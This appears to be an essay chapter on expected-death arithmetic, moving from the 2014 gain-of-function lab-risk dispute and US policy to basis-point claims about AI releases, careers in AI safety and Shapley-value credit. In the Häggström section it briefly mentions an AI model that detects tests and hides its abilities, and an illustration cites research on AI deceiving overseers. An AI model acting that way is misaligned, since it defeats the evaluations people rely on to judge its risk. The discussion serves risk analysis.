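
Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, responded to each of Fouchier's changes. On the first, they argued that if the true rate of viral infections were 0.15 per cent, 2,044 laboratory-years would produce about three on average, with a 5 per cent chance of none. A record with no viral infections therefore rules out only rates above about 0.15 per cent, not far below their original 0.2 per cent. They added that viruses had infected workers in high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories usually underreport infections.

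They also objected to counting people with access, some of whom might rarely enter the laboratory, and preferred counting hours worked. They called the factor of 10 for equipment and training arbitrary. They argued that the factors for vaccines and drugs partly counted the same protection twice, because many workers in the historical record had been vaccinated and treated too.

I think their argument was stronger on this last point, though it depends on the pathogen. The records cover many agents, and some of the workers in them would have had no vaccine. Someone would have to check the records agent by agent to determine how much of Fouchier's factor of 14 for vaccines and drugs was double counting.

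The estimate of the chance of spread rested on even weaker evidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker about 5 to 8 times less infectious, whereas Fouchier had assumed 100 times. Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the exposure. In three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had sent dangerous material from a secure laboratory to another laboratory, believing it was harmless, and no precaution in the first laboratory would have protected people in the second. Fouchier answered that none of these incidents had infected anyone.

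He did concede that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures cannot stop a person from deliberately removing a virus. However, he offered no revised number and complained that "apocalyptic scenarios" had harmed the debate.

The two sides also disagreed about how deadly the viruses would be. Fouchier said that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly in people, and that the 60 per cent fatality rate for H5N1 left out mild cases that no doctor had recorded. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence of many missing mild cases, though they granted that the question was open. Their better reply was that if animal results are a poor guide to what happens in people, the risk is smaller but the case for doing the research is weaker too. Suppose only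 a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets are dangerous to humans. The expected deaths fall to a quarter, which is still a great many, but three of every four alarms that health officials raise over natural viruses resembling these strains will be false.

Later critics have said that the 2014 rates were too high, perhaps by a factor of ten or more per worker. One way to test this is to multiply the rates by the number of workers, which is very small. With 100 workers, the lowest rate, 0.05 per cent per worker a year, would mean a pandemic every 20 years, and the highest, 0.6 per cent, one every 20 months. The high end looks untenable, but the low end is hard to rule out. It would clearly be wrong if 10,000 people did this research, because it would then mean five pandemics a year. The critics also point out, correctly, that most accidents infect nobody and most infections go no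 further, but the 2014 calculation started from infections rather than accidents, and its low estimate already assumed that 95 per cent of them would die out.

The research's good safety record does little to settle the disagreement either. Fouchier cited a decade of transmission studies without a recorded infection. If six laboratories had worked for all ten years, a rate of 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year would predict about 0.12 infections, so both sides would expect a clean record.

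Klotz (2019) calculated lower figures of 8,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year using one fatality rate and 109 using another. The second figure is about a twentieth of the lowest 2014 estimate, but still far higher than any Fouchier would accept.

The calculation focused the dispute, but only on some of the inputs. Fouchier could identify the numbers he rejected, and his opponents could point out which of his replacements lacked data. Better records could establish how often workers get infected, and clinical studies provide evidence on how much the drugs help. But nobody can safely measure how many people a new virus would kill, and that input widened the 2014 range more than any other.

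### The benefits side of the sum

Fouchier noted that natural influenza pandemics arrive about every 30 years, so the next one is much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. His opponents' figures are consistent with this, at roughly 3 per cent a year for a natural pandemic and at most 0.1 per cent for one from a single laboratory. But the comparison supports the research only if the research makes natural pandemics rarer or less deadly. If both kinds of pandemic kill the same number of people, a laboratory-year with a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent risk would have to prevent 0.3 to 3 per cent of the expected deaths from a year of natural pandemic risk to offset the expected deaths it causes.

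Nobody in the exchange produced such a number. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no discernible effect of the H5N1 experiments on preparations for an H5N1 pandemic. They also argued that the experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as safer influenza research or better surveillance. The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* describes this as judging the experiments by their marginal benefits over safer approaches.

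### Funding rules before and after the sum

The 2014 calculation did not cause the US funding pause. Influenza researchers had already voluntarily halted some of this work for about a year from January 2012, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The government announced its pause on new funding in October 2014, two months before Lipsitch and Inglesby published an article supporting the pause. An earlier form of the argument was already in print in Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, and may have played some part.

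During the pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned the kind of study that Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for. The government's biosecurity advisory board reported that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific assessed the risks and benefits, and that NIH ordered a separate ethical analysis (NSABB, 2016). The leader of Gryphon's study explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) that it measured how much the risk changed when researchers worked with modified strains instead of natural ones. This is closer to what a funding decision changes, because a laboratory that stops working with modified strains may well keep working with natural ones, which can also escape.

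The study was hard for outsiders to check because it ran to about a thousand pages and commentators had less than a month before the advisory board's January 2016 meeting. For that reason, Klotz's *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) covered only the chapter on accidents.

The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals under a new framework. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the framework applied to pathogens "likely" to spread widely and "likely" to be highly virulent. Reviewers could attach very different probabilities to the word "likely". In May 2024 the White House announced broader rules, which ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024) said would take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended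 federally funded research of this kind and called for another new policy.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might produce such an outcome needs a full risk-benefit assessment and an independent review. The policy sets no limit on expected deaths or on the probability of an accident. The ban depends on what an experiment could create, so a laboratory with Fouchier's infection rate and one with Klotz's would face the same ban.

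Expected deaths would differ between projects that the policy treats alike. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These facts would lower the second and fourth inputs in the 2014 calculation.

Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, was not satisfied. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying that the "error bars" on how agencies could apply the policy range from too permissive to too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk banning useful research (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and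 the 2025 suspension stays in force until they have issued it and the new review system exists.

A decade after the dispute, *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research* (2024), a task force report from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, still called for empirical studies of laboratory safety. Better data on the first input may come from a different rule, which NIH (2026) proposed in August. It would have the institutions NIH supports report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, and every incident at the two highest safety levels. NIH's existing reporting rules cover research with genetically engineered material, and the draft would also cover natural pathogens that cause disease in humans.

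## Basis-point claims about ordinary decisions by AI organisations

People also estimate how much launching a language model or founding a research institute changes the odds of human extinction. A typical estimate is one basis point, or 820,000 expected deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby could start from records of laboratory infections, but nobody has a comparable record for these decisions.

### Eight million lives and an institute for mathematicians

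In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had recently won a Fields Medal, announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026), he is its co-founder and scientific director, and the institute will skip academic peer review so that it can publish quickly. Tsimerman asked Timothy Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed and explained why on his blog in October. He wrote that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the work is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

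Even if the 0.1 per cent means ten basis points, the sentence is conditional, and it would be just as true if mathematicians had no hope of achieving the cut. Estimating how many deaths their work would avert also requires their chance of success. If they have a 1 in 10 chance of making the full cut and otherwise change nothing, their work averts 820,000 expected deaths, compared with 8,200 if the chance is 1 in 1,000.

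Gowers doesn't claim to know that chance. He joined mainly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and, with stakes this high, wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. That is a good reason, and it would still hold if the eight million were far too high. The eight million also covers everything mathematicians might achieve together, but the effect of Gowers's own decision is the difference between a panel with him on it and a panel with whoever would have taken his seat.

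Gowers reports that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical foundations, especially in the short term. Tsimerman wants both because he thinks the problem needs everyone who can help. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk by two percentage points. A campaign that raised the chance of a treaty by five percentage points would then cut the risk by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points, the same as Gowers's figure for mathematics. For a mathematician who could do either job, each would be worth eight million lives in expectation. Tsimerman's case for pursuing both works best for people who would otherwise have kept proving theorems, which probably describes most of the mathematicians he hopes to recruit.

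### A 1 in 10,000 risk from GPT-5

The other example comes from a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. Joseph Miller had posted "Why I'm doing PauseAI", about a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI, and a reader asked what level of risk he would accept. Miller answered that he would accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new model in OpenAI's GPT series of language models. He guessed that GPT-5, which did not exist yet, would carry roughly that risk, so he would have been content for OpenAI to release it and then pause.

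Ted Sanders, who describes himself on the forum as a member of technical staff at OpenAI, replied that one ten-thousandth of 8 billion people is 800,000 "current lives lost in expectation". He added that anyone who thinks GPT-5 is worth that many lives must have high hopes for it.

Miller, the campaigner, was prepared to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk, and Sanders, of OpenAI, found that tolerance "wild". Sanders never said that GPT-5 carried such a risk. He took Miller's number and showed what accepting it would mean.

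Miller thought that well-behaved advanced AI might cure ageing and help with other threats to humanity. He listed Toby Ord's estimates for some of these threats, including 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcano. On those numbers, GPT-5 could offset one basis point of risk by removing 0.3 per cent of the pandemic risk, a tenth of the nuclear risk or all of the supervolcano risk. The threshold is therefore less extreme than it looks, provided that AI would lower the other risks. Miller doubted that it would, and thought AI progress was more likely to raise the risks from pandemics and other human activity before it lowered them.

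Another commenter told Sanders that his headline number wasn't very useful, because anything that steers civilisation on this scale comes out at a very large number of lives. This is correct for comparing two extinction risks, since multiplying both by 8 billion doesn't change which is larger. Converting a risk into lives helps more when weighing it against a different kind of benefit, such as better software or a new drug, because a reader can then ask whether the benefit is worth 800,000 lives.

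Someone else in the thread thought 800,000 was far too low, because a dangerous AI might also cause disasters that don't kill everyone. The commenter assumed that death tolls would follow the same statistical distribution as deaths in wars, and arrived at 67.6 million. The commenter is right that Sanders's figure leaves out smaller disasters. But the 67.6 million estimate is unsound because its distribution starts at about 25 million deaths, which treats a catastrophe of at least that size as certain.

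Despite these complications, Sanders's arithmetic is valuable because it shows how much harm a 0.01 per cent risk can represent. A manager with a launch date could easily treat that risk as zero, but it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, about a tenth of the number of people who die from air pollution in a year. If a company could really remove one basis point of risk by delaying a product for a month, the delay would do as much good as a very large public health programme and would deserve as much attention as a government gives to such a programme.

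### How much risk a release may carry

The mathematician Olle Häggström made a more careful argument about GPT-5 in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, a paper dated 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released the model. He asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two family members. A bridge ahead has started to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes. Any sane passenger would decline, because the jump has a 1 per cent chance of killing all four people in the car, or 0.04 expected deaths.

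Häggström compares the taxi driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. The model could do far more good than a taxi ride that ends five minutes early, but it could also kill 8 billion people instead of four, and nobody has a reliable figure for the probability. The driver also asks his passengers first, whereas Altman has asked hardly any of the people he may be putting at risk.

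Häggström then considers how small a risk must be to ignore. He dismisses a risk of 10⁻³⁰, since crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He uses one in a million as an illustration, not as an estimate for GPT-5.

Häggström gives the 8,000 expected deaths very serious weight, but will not say that they are enough to rule out a release, or how large the benefits would have to be to justify one. He is cautious because multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss reminds him of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Decision theorists still disagree about when such reasoning is valid.

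His argument depends more on the burden of proof. He puts the current risk from AI well into double-digit percentages and accepts that others may disagree, but says developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model. He thinks their existing tests can't show this. Developers can't test every situation a model will be used in, and a model that can detect a test could hide its abilities. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 after concluding that it was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, but said the risks needed further research.

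Simple statistics support him. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million tests without a failure, all representative of real use. Even then, the limit would apply to each request, and a widely used model answers far more than a million requests.

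A developer might instead argue for a higher limit. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent, reasoning that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might save us from them. Häggström warns against applying a figure like this to each release separately, because the chance of survival would fall to about 49 per cent after 35 releases at 2 per cent each. Aaronson's number makes more sense as a limit for the whole of AI development, which would cover about 200 releases at Miller's risk of 1 in 10,000 each.

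In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders asks what he would have thought of the first atomic test in 1945 if the evidence that it could not ignite the atmosphere had been weaker. (He is not the Ted Sanders of the forum exchange, though he too has worked at OpenAI, where he spent three years on teams trying to make AI systems safe.) He isn't sure where he would have drawn the line, but he thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. That is more than 300 times the limit attributed to Arthur Compton, but it is a risk Saunders would probably have rejected, so the two men may have agreed about the test.

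| Figure | What it describes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | The most Aaronson would accept from AI development as a whole | 164 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | The cut in risk that Gowers supposes mathematicians might achieve | 8.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | A risk that Saunders thinks too high for the 1945 test | 2.3 million (1945 population) |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most Miller would accept from each new GPT | 820,000 |
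| 1 in a million | An illustration that Häggström uses for GPT-5 | 8,200 |

Saunders spends more of his essay on how an organisation should reach its decision. He argues that before imposing a significant risk on other people, it should write down the case for doing so, including the harms to the rest of society, and examine the benefits as rigorously as the risks. People without a stake in the result should then review the case. The benefits should also far exceed the harms, in case the calculation is wrong. A benefit-to-harm ratio of 10 might be enough if the organisation is confident that it hasn't made a tenfold error, but a ratio of 1.1 would be too low.

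By that standard, a release with a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction would need benefits worth about 8 million lives, and the evidence for the risk and the benefits would have to be equally good. Saunders ranks evidence from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, down to "vibes", meaning that people have used the system a little and it seems fine. He would prefer a demonstration that the risk is acceptably low whatever the benefits, but he fears nobody will understand these systems well enough to provide one. Miller called his figure of 1 in 10,000 a guess, which would put it near the bottom of the ranking.

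### What one uneventful release shows

A commenter in the discussion of *AI pause can be the best course of action* predicted that if campaigners tried to stop the release of GPT-5, the model would come out, nothing terrible would happen, the same would happen with the next two models, and the idea of a pause would become a laughing stock. This is a plausible forecast of public opinion. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and humanity has survived, but that does not show that Miller's estimate was wrong, because he put the probability of survival at 99.99 per cent.

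Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little the survival proves. Let R be the hypothesis that the release carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction, Z the hypothesis that it carried no risk at all, and S the fact that everyone survived. Then

P(R|S) = P(S|R) × P(R) / [P(S|R) × P(R) + P(S|Z) × P(Z)].

Someone who began by thinking R and Z equally likely would put in 0.5 for both P(R) and P(Z). Survival has a probability of 0.9999 under R and 1 under Z, so

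P(R|S) = (0.9999 × 0.5) / (0.9999 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.499975.

The person's confidence in the 1 in 10,000 risk should fall from 50 per cent to 49.9975 per cent. Survival would be much stronger evidence against larger risks.

| Risk claimed for each release | Confidence in the claim after one survival, starting from 50% | Safe releases needed to make "no risk" 20 times as likely as the claim |
|---|---|---|
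| 50% | 33.3% | 5 |
| 10% | 47.4% | 29 |
| 1% | 49.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.975% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.9975% | About 30,000 |

An uneventful release is therefore strong evidence against a prediction of probable doom from GPT-5, but it is hardly any evidence against Miller's number and does not support it either. Basis-point claims in general are nearly impossible to test by experience, because the outcome could contradict them only once in 10,000 tries. The figures in the table also hold only if any disaster would already have happened. A release could do its damage more slowly, for example by pushing competitors to cut corners on a later model, and survival so far would then be even weaker evidence.

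What people learned about GPT-5's abilities is better evidence than their survival. Miller doubted that the gap between GPT-4 and superhuman ability was small, but he was "not 1 in 10,000 confident" that it wasn't. Reviewers soon found that GPT-5 was not a leap to superhuman ability. Wildeford's *GPT-5* found that the model's result on a test of advanced mathematics was in line with the existing trend, and summed up the general impression as "meh". *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* quotes the AI safety communicator Rob Miles, who thought the model was over-hyped but a reasonable improvement, also on trend.

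Suppose Miller's figure had come from a 1 per cent chance that GPT-5 would be a huge leap, multiplied by a 1 per cent chance that such a leap would be fatal. If the reviews then lowered the chance of a hidden leap to 0.01 per cent, the risk from the model would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and the expected deaths from 820,000 to 8,200. A few days of testing would then have cut the estimate a hundredfold, although the survival of the human race barely changed it.

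### Only 1,000 basis points to remove

A claim to have removed one basis point of risk is almost impossible to refute on its own, but many such claims are easier to check together, because the claimed reductions can't add up to more than the total risk.

AI researchers discuss odds of catastrophe of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, in a post quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. If the total risk is 10 per cent, or 1,000 basis points, then everyone working on the problem would together remove 1,000 basis points if they succeeded completely.

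Suppose an organisation has 50 employees who each make one notable decision a week, such as hiring someone or publishing a paper, and credit each decision with reducing the risk by one basis point. After 20 weeks, the claimed reductions would total 1,000 basis points. If the claims were right, the organisation would have eliminated the entire risk without any contribution from other organisations. An employee could make any one of these claims in good faith, and a colleague would struggle to disprove it, but nearly all of them must be too high.

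Dividing the total risk reduction among all the decisions gives a more realistic estimate of each one's effect. Suppose that 100 organisations each make 200 important decisions a year, and that over ten years they halve a 10% risk. Their 200,000 decisions have then removed 500 basis points, an average of 0.0025 each. That is one four-hundredth of the claimed basis point, but still about 2,050 expected deaths averted per decision. The estimate assumes that the whole effort succeeds.

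The average contribution per person can also overstate what one more person would add. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* made this point about a calculation that gave the alignment research community a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster and divided it by the number of people in the field. The commenter argued that the chance with 500 people is surely much more than half the chance with 1,000, so later recruits add less than earlier ones.

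The limit applies when decisions are added up in sequence and each is credited only with the further change it makes. Claims made separately can add up to more than the total even if each is correct. Suppose a company has a monitoring team that can spot a dangerous model and a board that can withdraw it. Together they remove 30 basis points of risk, but neither removes any alone. Losing either would undo the whole reduction, so each can truthfully say that 30 basis points depend on it. Adding the two claims to get 60 in an annual report would be wrong, because the total reduction is only 30.

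Organisations can also remove more than 1,000 basis points if others keep adding new risk, for instance by building more dangerous systems. This doesn't justify the 50 employees' claims, because if every decision they make matters enough to lower the risk by a basis point, some of their mistakes presumably matter enough to raise it, and those increases should be counted too.

### Decisions that come without a number

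People who explain decisions at AI companies often leave out the expected-death calculation. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He thought the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and he did not believe that its benefits currently justified building superintelligence. He took the job anyway, without giving a figure for how much his work there would change the risk.

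Readers of Carlsmith's post worried about the Anthropic shares he planned to accept as part of his pay. One wrote that humanity can measure AI risk so poorly that it will seldom be obvious whether a given action helps, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when things are this unclear. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and said he would keep the question under review. A basis-point figure would have made the problem worse, because readers could not have checked it and Carlsmith would have had a financial reason to see his employer's work in a good light.

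The same holds for a change of company policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the third version of Anthropic's safety rules reduces risk more effectively than the old one, and that some of the old rules had perverse effects. It adds that neither version could keep the risk low while compliance is voluntary. If a writer doubts whether a rule raises or lowers risk, estimating its effect to the nearest basis point does not help.

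In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, one reader quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky gave his personal view of when an AI company should stop. He said that if the company is unsure whether its model is dangerous, the big question is what a pause would accomplish. Governments and rival companies might take the warning seriously, or they might laugh and carry on. A company that announces a pause and takes credit for averting the whole risk from its model has assumed that they will take the warning seriously.

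### Building an estimate from a causal path

An organisation that wants to put a number on how much its decision would lower the risk should list the steps leading from the decision to the lower risk and give a probability for each. Suppose a mathematical institute is deciding whether to spend a year on a method for checking that an AI system will stay under control. The figures below are invented for illustration.

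| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| The work produces a usable method | 10% |
| A leading developer adopts it, if it exists | 20% |
| The developer would not otherwise have had anything as good in time, if it adopts it | 30% |
| Cut in extinction risk if all three happen | 0.5 percentage points |
| Product | 0.3 basis points, or 246,000 expected deaths averted |

The result is about a thirty-third of the ten basis points in Gowers's sentence, even though every step looks fairly optimistic. The main advantage of splitting the estimate into steps is that people can dispute them individually. An engineer at an AI company may know that developers rarely adopt outside methods, and can lower the 20 per cent estimate without having a view on how likely the end of the world is.

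A long chain of probabilities can also give different answers to readers who interpret one of its conditions differently. Sanders had encountered this problem with a forecast he helped write of whether transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the whole economy, would arrive by 2043. The forecast multiplied the probabilities of five developments, which came to about 1 per cent, and then allowed a 62 per cent chance that a disruption such as a pandemic would derail progress. A critic objected that if all five developments happened by 2043, they would probably happen only just before then, leaving little time for a disruption. Sanders replied that the 62 per cent covered disruptions on the way to the five developments, in a world otherwise on course for them.

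Adding steps also tends to push the product down. Six steps at 50 per cent each give 1.6 per cent, while six at 80 per cent give 26 per cent, and few people can tell by introspection whether they believe the 50 or the 80. A chain also describes only one route. Sanders conceded to another critic that his forecast had given no explicit probability to some scenarios, and that including them would produce much higher numbers. The institute's method might likewise do good in an unlisted way, such as persuading a regulator that certain systems cannot be made safe.

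The project might also do harm. Better understanding of AI systems can help developers build more powerful ones sooner, and an institute that publishes quickly has less time to notice that a result is dangerous. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the work raises the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, the expected harm is 0.25 basis points, or 205,000 deaths. Subtracting this from the expected benefit of 246,000 leaves 41,000. The benefit is then only 1.2 times the harm, far short of the tenfold margin that Saunders has in mind. If the chance is 10 per cent, the project does more harm than good.

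The same calculation is needed for the alternative. Suppose the same people could instead campaign for a treaty and raise its chance of success by 1 in 10,000, and that the treaty would cut the risk by three percentage points after allowing for its own harms. That comes to 0.03 basis points, or 24,600 expected deaths averted, so the mathematics looks better. But if the chance of harm from the mathematics is 5.5 per cent instead of 5, its net benefit drops to 20,500 expected deaths averted, which is less than the treaty campaign's.

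## The expected effect of one more AI safety researcher

Estimates of what a career in AI safety is worth tend to start with the whole field and work down to one person, because a student deciding whether to enter the field usually has no project yet. An organisation weighing a specific project can instead list the steps by which it would lower the risk.

A short model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum estimates the effect of one more AI safety researcher. Its assumptions are that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number would be 100,000, and that going from nobody to the ideal number would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The total effect grows as the logarithm of the workforce, so each newcomer adds less than the one before. Under these assumptions, one more person averts 49 microdooms. If every such catastrophe means extinction, that person's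 career averts about 400,000 expected deaths.

### Deriving the 49 microdooms

Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of the workforce buys the same cut in risk. Let R(n) be the cut that n people achieve. A formula that has this property and reaches 20 points at 100,000 people is

R(n) = 0.2 × ln(n) / ln(100,000).

The effect of the 351st person is then

R(351) − R(350) = 0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.2 × 0.002853 / 11.513 = 0.0000496,

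which is 49.6 microdooms, or 406,000 expected deaths. The formula breaks down when nobody works in the field, because zero has no logarithm. Using n + 1 in place of n repairs this and gives 49.4, which rounds to the published 49.

The result is very close to 0.2 / (n × ln(100,000)), so it is proportional to the 20 points and halves whenever the workforce, n, doubles. The ideal size hardly matters, since raising it from 100,000 to 10 million people only lowers the answer from 49.6 to 35.4.

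The figure of 350 is also out of date. A count in 2025 found about 1,100 full-time workers, and *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the field at roughly 2,000 people.

| People already in the field | If the ideal workforce cuts the risk by 20 points | If it cuts the risk by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 49.6 microdooms (406,000 expected deaths) | 5.0 microdooms (40,600) |
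| 1,100 | 15.8 microdooms (129,000) | 1.6 microdooms (12,900) |
| 2,000 | 8.7 microdooms (71,000) | 0.87 microdooms (7,100) |

The forum post says that one more professional averts at least one microdoom on every version of its model. This is not quite true if we assume 2,000 people and a two-point fall.

The logarithmic curve also implies that the first 350 people have achieved half of what 100,000 could, since R(350) is 10.2 points. Anyone who thinks the field has accomplished little so far should reject the curve and the estimate of 49 microdooms that depends on it.

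It isn't clear what to put in its place. One reader of Jordan Taylor's 2022 model, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, suggested that each doubling of effort cuts the risk by 5 to 10 per cent in relative terms. Another doubted that anyone could write down a concrete curve, since returns might rise over some stretches. A brilliant researcher might have no hope of solving the problem alone but a fair chance with the support of a whole organisation, so the next recruit could be worth more than the last.

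### If a few people do most of the good

The forum post's second model drops the assumption that researchers are interchangeable. In this model, the 350 people together cut the risk by ten percentage points, and the most effective tenth account for 90 per cent of the cut. Their impact follows a Pareto distribution, a skewed curve that economists use to describe large fortunes. The median person averts 31 microdooms and someone at the 90th percentile averts 269. The average is 286, above the 90th percentile, because a few people at the top avert far more than the rest.

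In the published percentiles, impact falls steeply with rank, roughly in proportion to 1/k^1.35 for the person ranked k from the top. If this pattern holds all the way up, the most effective person accounts for about a third of the total, or more than three percentage points of extinction risk. It is hard to believe that anyone now in the field has that much impact.

Taylor argues that people who can't tell where they would rank should expect the average contribution, not the median one. The probability reasoning is right, but people learn something about their rank from their record, and most will learn that they are not near the top. The figure of 286 microdooms is also one person's share of what the present group achieves, not the difference a newcomer makes, since someone else might have taken the same job.

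Other estimates try to allow for this. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, set out to find a floor by choosing sceptical inputs:

- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75 per cent.
- Each doubling of all the research done so far cuts that risk by 5 per cent of itself.
- A graduate's short career before the arrival of human-level AI adds 1.7 researcher-years to a total of about 15,000.
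- Someone else would have done 70 per cent of the graduate's work anyway.

The risk then falls by 0.0075 × 0.05 × log₂(15,001.7/15,000) × 0.3, or about 0.018 microdooms. That means about 150 fewer expected deaths among people alive now.

Hazem had attributed the 0.75 per cent figure to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but in May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25 per cent. The correct figure raises the result 33-fold, from about 150 expected deaths to about 5,000. Hazem didn't know where the wrong number had come from, but thought it had probably been included without being checked while an AI model was finding sources. The error went uncorrected for nearly six weeks. Readers couldn't have spotted it from the result alone, because 150 looks as plausible as 5,000.

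| Estimate for one person | Microdooms averted | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, low case | 0.01 | 82 |
| Hazem, original inputs | 0.018 | 150 |
| Hazem, corrected | 0.6 | 5,000 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, middle case | 10 | 82,000 |
| Logarithmic model, 350 people | 49.6 | 406,000 |
| Average under the Pareto model | 286 | 2.3 million |

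The largest figure is nearly 30,000 times the smallest. Much of that gap comes from different guesses about how far research lowers the risk, and as Hazem says, nobody has measured this.

### Dividing the credit

In both the logarithmic and Pareto models, 350 people remove about ten percentage points of risk, but one model gives a marginal effect of 49.6 microdooms per person and the other gives an average of 286.

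If each of the 350 people claimed the marginal effect, their claims would total about 17,400 microdooms, or 1.7 points, although the group has removed 10.2. No one would claim the other 8.5 points. The field would lose little if any one person left, though it would lose a great deal if they all did. Where people depend on each other's work, their claims add up to more than their combined effect, as when the monitoring team and the board each took credit for the same 30 basis points.

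Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, proposes crediting people with their Shapley value, a concept from game theory, instead of the usual marginal effect, which Sempere calls counterfactual impact. A person's Shapley value is the amount their arrival adds when the members of a group join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

Suppose Ana and Ben each study how an AI system might deceive its overseers, and Cleo, who works for the developer, is the only person who can get a fix adopted. Cleo and either researcher avert 20 microdooms, and all three avert 30. They avert none unless Cleo and at least one researcher take part.

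| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cleo adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Loss if only this person leaves | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The Shapley values add up to 30, apart from rounding, and the losses in the bottom row add up to 50. *Shapley values an introductory example* recommends the method because its values sum to the team's total, so no achievement is counted twice.

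But a Shapley value is a poor guide to whether Ana should quit. If Ben and Cleo stay whatever happens, the group loses 10 microdooms when Ana goes, not 6.7. The bottom row is the right one for her decision, and for a funder deciding whether to renew her salary. A funder deciding about both researchers at once can't use either row and has to compare the world with both of them to the world with neither. The group loses 30 microdooms if both go, while their separate losses add up to 20 and their Shapley values to 13.3.

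Marginal estimates are unreliable, even for a single decision, when benefits come in large steps rather than gradually. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that the movement's way of assessing charities relies on an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts. For example, an inspection team that can't operate with fewer than ten people produces no benefit until the tenth joins. Crediting each recruit with one-tenth of the benefit is a sensible guess for somebody who doesn't know how many colleagues there will be, but it doesn't match any recruit's actual effect.

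### Pascal's mugging

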